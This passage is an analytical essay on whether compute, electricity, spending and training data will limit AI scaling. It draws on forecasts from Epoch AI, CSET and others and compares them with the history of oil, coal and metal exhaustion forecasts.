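Extending the trend, Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 percent would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion. The ninth-power relationship gives only about 1,800 times as much computation. The larger figure matches a fourteenth-power relationship, a cruder estimate they based on the hardware researchers reported using. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and put the cost at 10¹⁹ dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They argued, without giving a year, that deep learning would soon have to become much more efficient or stagnate.

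The best published error on ImageNet fell to about 9 percent by 2022 and has hardly changed since, so the 5 percent target has not been met. This is weak evidence that computing power is limiting progress. Researchers estimated in 2021 that about 6 percent of the test's labels were wrong. If so, a model that identified every photograph correctly would still miss the target. By then, much of the field's money and attention had also moved to language models.

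In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) projected the cost of continued growth in AI training compute. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Using Google's rental prices for its chips, Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend continued, the largest run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the entire output of the United States by June 2026. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.

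Chips would run short even sooner. By the end of 2025, training a single model that kept to the trend would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so Lohn and Musser also expected delays as thousands of chips exchanged results. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

They were right. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reports slower growth in the early 2020s, and Epoch AI estimates growth since 2020 at about 5 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4 to 6. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 a year earlier. If the old trend had continued, the largest run when Grok 4 came out would have been roughly 900 times as big and cost over $2 trillion at 2021 prices.

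This forecast was better than most oil forecasts, partly because it was more modest. Lohn and Musser predicted that compute's extreme growth rate would fall, and said that AI would continue to progress through better algorithms and more specialised uses. The growth rate fell by more than half, but compute still grew fivefold a year. American oil output, by contrast, shrank for 38 years after 1970.

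### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* allowed for growth in supply too. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that figure kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ after six years, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The study estimated separately how large a run each input would allow by 2030.

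| Input | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Text, images and video, without synthetic data |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Minimum delays between chips |

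The estimate for power shows how they worked:

1. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the run needed 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large.
3. By 2030, chips should do four times as much work per watt, less precise arithmetic should double that, and runs should last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
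4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.
5. American data centres might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts.

The margin between 6 and 8 gigawatts is thin given that the last step multiplies two guesses. But the researchers assumed that nobody would build more power stations than utilities and analysts already expected. They put the cost of powering the chips in 2030 at about 40 percent of the cost of the chips themselves, so a determined company could afford to build more. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new American plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes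 about ten.

Latency, the least familiar limit, restricts how many updates a model can make during training, because each update must finish before the next can start and signals take time to travel. Suppose data centres across the United States share a training run over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each update needs two trips round the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. If each update uses 60 million tokens, the model can process 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. The formula that links tokens to compute, *C* = 0.3*D*², then gives about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the projected run.

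Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity supply would be the first limit on larger runs and chip supply the second. "Probably" seems slightly strong, since this figure is in the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of its estimated range for the largest run that electricity supply would allow. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would want to pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

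A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also concluded that growth could continue. It listed the most credible reasons the trend might change: investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up. In a paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

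### How supply has responded

The computing power of new AI chips has grown about as fast as the 2024 study projected. The study assumed that each year factories would make 30 to 100 percent more AI chips and the chips would become 44 percent faster, so new computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the actual factor since 2024 was about 2.5, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

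The study also identified the right bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. Supplies of processors were adequate. Memory makers had been shifting production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, and ordinary memory then became scarce too. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers, said it would close its consumer memory business to supply data centres. High prices attract investment in chips, as they do in oil, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

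Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases a forecast on such delays. A developer that wants a few million dollars' worth of computing can rent it almost at once. Larger investments take longer:

| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | None |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
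| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a round ten times as large, so longer waits slow growth. By this estimate, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate is rough, and the same article mentions a figure of eight months. Waits can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. The forecast applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

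Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest known data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In July 2026 the largest known site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require almost 20 million H100s. At the recent pace, one site would reach that number in the spring of 2029.

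For the world as a whole, the limit is further off than the growth rates suggest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts in January. If they all ran at 40 percent of full speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about a day. If the largest run grows fivefold each year and the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total doubles every year. It would then rise from one day of the world's computing to about 36 days, or a tenth of a year, in a little over five years. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the chip supply until about 2030, but not for much longer.

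### The spending needed

Money could run short sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to figures that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. American output is roughly $32 trillion a year and grows by about 5 percent a year before inflation is taken out. If the companies' spending kept growing by 77 percent, the time until it equalled a tenth of American output would be

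*T* = ln(3,200/725) / ln(1.77/1.05) = 2.8 years

That would happen in 2029. Slower growth changes the answer a great deal:

| Yearly growth in spending | Years to a tenth of output | Years to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 77 percent | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 40 percent | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 20 percent | 11 | 16 |
| 5 percent | Never | Never |

The four companies' planned spending in 2026 is already about 2.3 percent of American output. This comparison is only for scale, because some of the money pays for chips from Taiwan and buildings in other countries, and not all of it is for AI. Lohn and Musser gave almost the same figure, 2.2 percent, for the Apollo programme, but they seem to have confused its share of the federal budget with its share of the economy. NASA's entire budget peaked at less than 1 percent of output in the 1960s.

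Growth of 77 percent is therefore very unlikely to last until 2029. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The 2024 study assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, so growth in computing power would slow less than growth in spending. If spending grew 40 percent a year, computing power would still double annually.

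The best counterargument is that customers have started to pay for the investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in twelve months, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Anthropic's revenue rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Revenue cannot keep growing this fast either, but its growth makes the spending look less dependent on distant returns.

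### Doing more with each operation

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Lohn and Musser noted that the computation needed to match one early image-recognition model fell by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation, or a factor of about 2.2 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Ho and a different group put many tests on a common scale and found rates of improvement that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

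The uncertainty in this interval compounds over time. If the computing power needed for training halves every 14 months, training becomes about 20 times as efficient over five years. If it halves every eight months, the gain is about 180 times, and if every five months, about 4,000 times. Nobody can say when a shortage of chips would stop progress without knowing which of these rates is closest to the truth.

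Forecasts that hold algorithms fixed can go wrong quickly. CSET warned of sharply diminishing returns because increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had raised the share of programs it wrote correctly from about 65 to 75 percent. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92 percent on a standard programming test. Anthropic's chief executive later said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two tests may have differed, but models could clearly improve without a tenfold larger budget.

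Thompson and colleagues raised a fair doubt about counting on better algorithms. Researchers need a lot of computing power to find and test them, so a shortage of chips could slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in computing power. Some algorithmic improvements also help small models more than the largest ones.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people took its size as a sign that AI had reached a limit. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5.

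They attribute this to a change in method. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New techniques then made post-training far more productive. In the article's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

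OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have meant more experiments, more training problems and more time, while rivals were ahead in programming. It released a smaller model instead. Its total spending on computing for research and training still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A company that had run out of computing power could not have bought nearly twice as much, so the smaller final training run is poor evidence of a shortage.

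It is better evidence that larger pre-training runs had become less worthwhile than the alternative. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once post-training had caught up, but acknowledged that shortages of good data or training problems could prevent this. Its researchers also said that "training compute" is getting harder to define. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count too.

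### Ord's case for a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued in a series of essays that the switch to reinforcement learning brought a temporary boost. In a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Part of his argument is arithmetic. When reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pre-training, a developer can do ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 9 percent. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82 percent, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI made much the same point about GPT-5, estimating that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months, but not for much more than a year.

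Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently, because a model learns so little from each graded attempt. He estimated from the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when answering. Longer answers don't easily solve the problem, because the developer pays for the extra computation every time someone asks a question.

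Critics reply that pre-training still works about as well as it did, and that developers neglected it only while a cheaper method was available. Developers can now return to it with much larger machines. The biggest site in July 2026 had about seven times the computing power of the biggest in September 2024. Leading developers can also take chips from other users. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

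These replies show that larger runs are possible, but they don't refute Ord's main claim, that each further gain will cost more. The record of training runs fits his view so far. At fivefold growth, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but the largest known to Epoch AI was still a fifth of that. Developers may have trained larger models without saying so. Spending is easier to track, and in November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing three- to fourfold a year.

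## Whether the history of oil forecasts tells against limits on AI

People who doubt that a shortage of data or computing power will stop AI often point to the failed forecasts about oil. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Forecasts that oil would run short failed because supply responded to demand.
2. The inputs to AI respond to demand in the same way.

Therefore forecasts of a cap on AI deserve little weight.

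The failed oil forecasts are evidence against limits on AI only if they are a fair sample of forecasts that a resource will run out, and if data and computing power resemble oil in whatever made the oil supply respond to scarcity.

### Writers who compare data with oil

Ferguson and Levin (2024) make the argument most fully in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, an essay for Time magazine. They accept that developers are running out of cheap data. They write that only the cheaper kinds of oil were worth extracting before the 1973 embargo, and that high prices later made more expensive methods worthwhile. They expect the same to happen with data as AI earns more money. They cite estimates that search engines cannot reach 96 to 99.8 percent of online data, and that institutions such as the Smithsonian have digitised only about a tenth of their collections. Some potentially useful information,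 such as how surgeons move their hands, is not yet recorded.

Ferguson and Levin call these expensive sources "proven reserves", but most of them belong in the bottom row of McKelvey's table, which holds deposits that are known but too expensive to extract. Nobody can say when those deposits will become worth extracting. The essay mentions heating shale as one way to get at difficult oil, but American oil shale has been in the bottom row since before Hubbert's talk.

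The economics blog Marginal Revolution made a shorter version of the argument in *Are LLMs running out of data?* (December 2024), a reply to Sutskever's talk about peak data. The post says "Supply is elastic!" and suggests that developers could probably obtain more data at some price. Elasticity is the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price, and economists call supply elastic when the ratio is above 1. Oil's elasticity over a year or two is far below 1. In late 2026 American output was about 4 percent above EIA's January forecast at roughly double the expected price, an elasticity of about 0.04. EIA's forecasts for 2027 imply about 0.14. Supply does respond to price, but a small response can't sustain rapid growth.

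Outsell's *The Fallacy of Peak Data* rejects the comparison with oil altogether, arguing that content is renewable, like wind, because publishers keep producing it. Outsell is a consultancy that works on licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, so it has an interest in this view. Wind also supplies only a limited amount of energy each year, which weakens the argument. If the usable stock is 300 trillion tokens and grows by 3 percent a year, it gains 9 trillion tokens a year, less than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

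On the other side, *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) treats peak data as a major constraint and repeats the comparison with fossil fuel. But it argues that progress would continue after exponential growth ended, and expects developers to turn to memory, planning and tool use. Ferguson and Levin expect something fairly similar.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates an energy supply that responds to demand, and growth still reaches a limit. In the simulation, AI makes demand for energy grow by 15 percent a year, and solar and fusion plants expand as fossil fuels and uranium run down. Supply keeps up until 2200, when the Earth runs out of deuterium, a fusion fuel. Growth would reach other limits much sooner. At 15 percent a year, within about sixty years people would be using as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Like Hubbert's calculation with ten doublings,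 this proves that growth must end but doesn't help predict the next decade.

### Peaks that lasted

The first premise is wrong about some of the failures. Hubbert's 1974 forecast and Carter's warning went wrong largely because people used less oil after its price rose. Failures of this kind don't support the expectation that AI will keep growing at its present rate. If chips became so expensive that developers trained smaller models, growth would slow even if chips never ran out.

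The record also suffers from selection. Forecasts of global collapse that fail become famous, while a region that peaks and declines attracts little attention outside the industry. Some declines have lasted for decades:

| Resource | Peak year | Output at the peak | Output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coal | 1913 | 292 million tonnes | Less than 1 million tonnes |
| British oil | 1999 | 137 million tonnes | About 31 million tonnes |
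| Norwegian crude oil | 2001 | 3.1 million barrels a day | About 1.8 million barrels a day |

Nearly all of the British oil came from the North Sea. Brent crude averaged about $18 a barrel in 1999 and $112 in 2012, but British output fell by two-thirds over those years, to about 45 million tonnes. The higher price gave companies a strong reason to produce more, and they could use horizontal wells and every other modern technique. Taxes and the cost of working offshore made output fall faster, but the decline is hard to explain without depletion.

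Fiévet and colleagues show why a high price did not lead companies to extract the remaining oil. If small fields follow the same pattern as large ones, the North Sea has 10 to 100 times as many small fields as companies have found. But a platform is expensive even when the field is small. Developing Gaupe, a small Norwegian field, cost $380 million, while its estimated 1.2 million barrels were worth only $120 million at $100 a barrel. Fiévet and colleagues infer that fields below about 10 million barrels are not worth developing unless the price rises well above $100.

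Even in the North Sea, an early judgment that British oil output had peaked would have been wrong. Output reached 128 million tonnes in 1985 and had fallen to about 91 million by 1991, partly because companies had to halt production and rebuild for safety after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. It then rose to a new record. Norway's output has partly recovered since the giant Johan Sverdrup field opened in 2019.

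The British coal peak followed the most famous exhaustion forecast before Hubbert's. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons started from British output of 83.6 million tons in 1861 and its growth of 3.5 percent a year. Continued for a century, that growth gives

83.6 × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2,607 million tons in 1961

Jevons was showing that Britain could not mine so much coal, because the total mined by about 1970 would exceed the 83 billion tons that the geologist Edward Hull thought lay within reach. He argued that deeper mines would make coal expensive well before it ran out, and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper fuel.

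Growth did end 48 years later, and actual output in 1961 was about 190 million tons. But Britain has mined only about 27 billion tonnes in its history, a third of Hull's estimate. After 1913 it lost export markets, ships switched to oil, and later homes switched to gas. Power stations also began importing coal from open pits abroad, which cost less than coal from deep British mines. This is close to what Jevons feared. He was right that growth could not last and partly right about the reason, but wrong about what would follow, because the country kept getting richer using other fuels. He had considered petroleum as a substitute but thought its supply was much more limited than coal's.

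Lasting peaks are therefore common enough that a forecast of one is worth considering. Most are regional, however, and production elsewhere replaced the lost output. World coal output is now around 9 billion tonnes a year, about thirty times Britain's peak output. British buyers could import coal and oil, but a developer that has used all the text on the public web cannot get more of it elsewhere and would have to find a different kind of input.

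### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet on this dispute. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, while Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce. Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If their total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over the next ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

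People still cite the result as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with prices from 1900 to 2008:

| | Ten-year bets | Twenty-five-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Share Ehrlich would have won | 61.6 percent | 59.5 percent |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8 percent | 15.0 percent |

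The decade that Simon and Ehrlich happened to choose was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst. The decade from 1998 to 2008 was his best.

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and he probably was, but Ehrlich's 61.6 percent share of the ten-year periods is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it seems. Each period shares nine of its years with the next, so the data contain only about eleven separate decades. Ehrlich's share amounts to about seven of them, and eleven coin tosses give seven or more heads 27 percent of the time. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

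The long-run record of metal production supports Simon's view better than his bet does. According to an analysis quoted by Econlib, the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, at prices that have barely changed. Supply seems to have kept up with demand over the century, but the chance that it would do so in any particular decade was close to even. Forecasts of limits on AI mostly concern the next five or ten years, so the record for single decades is more relevant.

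### Betting on a trend to continue

Forecasters outside mining also predict slowdowns too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting growth in solar power to stop. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI ability and predicted that progress would flatten, but the next model released did much better than the curve predicted. These examples show that the mistake is easy to make, but not how often people make it, because they were chosen as cases where the forecast failed.

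Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In its version, a trend that has lasted *t* years has an *s*/(*t* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years. If rapid growth in AI began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent.

The same rule would have worked poorly for American oil. In 1956 production had been growing, with interruptions, for 97 years, so the rule gives a 14/(97 + 14) chance, about 13 percent, of a peak by 1970. Hubbert did better because he knew something about the oil. Astral Codex Ten accepts that understanding the process is better than using the rule, and asks anyone who forecasts a limit to explain their model. People who forecast when training text will run out can at least do that, since they have estimates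 of the stock and of how fast developers use it.

### How AI's inputs differ from oil

Hubbert told an interviewer in 1983 that "you can only use oil once" and said the same of metals. Deming replies that people recycle at least 60 metals. Text is even easier to reuse. This favours the optimists, because a country that runs short of oil has to burn less, while a shortage of new text cannot make existing models worse.

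However, each additional token helps a model less than the one before, so an increase in supply as large as oil's would be small for AI. The shale boom multiplied American oil output by about 2.7 in seventeen years, which was enough to discredit the forecasts of Hubbert's followers. By DeepMind's formula, multiplying the supply of text by 2.7 would reduce the part of a model's loss that depends on text by only about a quarter. If developers' use of text kept growing on Epoch AI's trend, they would use up the extra text in about fourteen months. The supply of AI's inputs would therefore have to respond many times faster than the supply of oil did, rather than "in the same way."

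Falling returns also make a shortage less damaging, because the missing text would have added little. A developer who finds that ten times as much text brings only a small improvement may sensibly spend the money elsewhere. Training sets would then stop growing for lack of demand, much as anthracite production did.

Another difference is that when oil runs short, its price rises, and drillers everywhere learn that producing more would be profitable. Much data has no market price. Several people may have a claim on the same private message, and the law may forbid a hospital to sell its records. Developers took most of their early training text from the web without paying for it, so nobody had produced it in response to demand from AI.

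Paying people to write new text would create a proper market, but that text would cost vastly more than the previous source. If writers earn $30 an hour and produce 750 words, or 1,000 tokens, in that time, a trillion tokens would cost $30 billion. Matching Llama 3's training set would cost $450 billion. Doubling Epoch AI's estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens would cost $9 trillion, and the added text would last less than ten months at the current rate of growth. By contrast, oil from new wells in the Permian costs two or three times what buyers paid in 1970. Epoch AI's researchers also judged that paying millions of people to write "is unlikely to be an economical way" to improve models (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

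Developers do pay for specialists' help. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that Mercor, a company that finds specialists to help train models, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $10 billion. Its yearly revenue rate was around $450 million. At 3 cents a token, that revenue would buy 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of Llama 3's training set, so developers must be paying for expertise rather than bulk. The price mechanism seems to work here as Ferguson and Levin expected, but it supplies small amounts of better training material.

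The analogy fits computing power much better. Chips and electricity have prices, manufacturers earn more when they make more, and the computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. No oil industry has ever grown that fast. Still, producers can respond to prices too late. American oil output took 38 years to start rising again, and new chip factories and transmission lines take years to build. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, a five-year delay would leave them at about an eightieth of the size the trend implies. A forecast of a plateau would then be right for practical purposes, even if the supply eventually arrived.

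AI developers may well respond to shortages faster than oil companies did. They were already using reinforcement learning on a large scale before anyone could show that human text had run out. Using a new training method doesn't require building a pipeline, and other developers can copy the method within months. This speed is probably the strongest reason to expect a limit on text to matter less than a limit on oil. But the argument depends on researchers finding more such methods, and no one can tell from the history of drilling whether they will.

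### What a substitute shows

Refineries can turn tight oil into petrol, just as they do with conventional oil. Substitutes for human text vary more, and some would change almost all of the present approach.

| Way round a shortage of text | Nearest counterpart in energy | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning books and buying private archives | Drilling in more expensive places | Pre-training on human text |
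| Repeating and paraphrasing text | Recovering more from old fields | Pre-training, with more learned from each page |
| Learning from graded attempts | Making liquid fuel from coal | Neural networks, with less reliance on human writing |
| A new method that needs far less data | Electric cars | Progress in AI, perhaps without today's kind of model |

Ferguson and Levin compare synthetic data to alternative energy, which is eroding the dominance of fossil fuels. The comparison supports their claim that AI will keep improving. But a world that runs on solar power no longer relies on oil, and an investor who owned only oil wells would have lost money. If a new method replaced large-scale pre-training, the predictions that pre-training would end and that AI would keep improving would both have been right.

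Substitutes can also move a shortage from one input to another. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trains models on the output of random computations before training them on real data. It reports that developers could in principle use computing power in place of data, but stresses that nobody knows whether this would work at scale or be economical. If it did, chips and electricity would become the limit instead of text. The paper warns that AI could use more energy if a shortage of data no longer held back investment. Jevons similarly argued that more efficient steam engines raised the total use of coal, because cheaper power had more uses.

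A technology that reaches its limit is not always replaced, even if earlier ones were. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as a series of technologies, with jets taking over as propeller aircraft approached their limit. The last record, about 3,500 kilometres an hour, was set in 1976. Engineers could probably build something faster, but no government or company has wanted to pay for it.

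Some of Hubbert's defenders kept his forecast correct by excluding tight oil after it had appeared. AI optimists can make the same mistake by counting every new technique as more "scaling", whatever it has in common with the old one. To claim that the present approach will last, they need to define it before the next method appears.

### Questions for an exhaustion forecast

The oil record supports a handful of questions that apply to any exhaustion forecast:

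1. What does it count?
2. Can the total grow?
3. How fast can supply grow compared with use?
4. At what cost?
5. What would refute it?

Here they are for Hubbert's 1956 forecast of American oil and the 2024 forecast of training text by Villalobos and colleagues:

| | Hubbert, 1956 | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Crude oil from ordinary reservoirs | Public text written by people |
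| Whether the total can grow | He allowed for 50 billion barrels more; new methods added more than that | Better filtering and repetition had already raised it thirtyfold in two years |
| How fast | Too slowly to prevent a 38-year decline | New text adds about 3 percent a year; training sets grow 2.4-fold |
| At what cost | No prices in the forecast | Paid writing judged uneconomical; no general supply curve |
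| What would refute it | Growth well past 1970, or a later and higher peak | Training sets that follow the trend past 2032 on new public human text alone |

A strength of Hubbert's forecast is that it gave dates and amounts that anyone could check. He was right about the 1970 peak and wrong about the long run. His forecast was weakest on whether the total amount of recoverable oil could grow, because he treated the methods of 1956 as nearly permanent.

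Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth in the total better than Hubbert did, since their highest estimate of the stock is ten times their lowest. They also conclude only that public text could be used up, which need not stop AI. But their forecast assumes that training sets keep growing at the recent rate. If developers slow down because of cost, the forecast will have been neither refuted nor tested. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a commentary on Epoch AI's work, lists other developments that the researchers said could make their dates wrong, including more efficient models, better synthetic data and large amounts of video from self-driving cars. It was fair to name these in advance, but each one makes a missed date easier to excuse.

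Outsiders cannot check the forecast while the leading developers keep their use of human text secret. Some companies release totals, but these can keep rising for years after new human writing runs short, because developers can add repeated and synthetic text.
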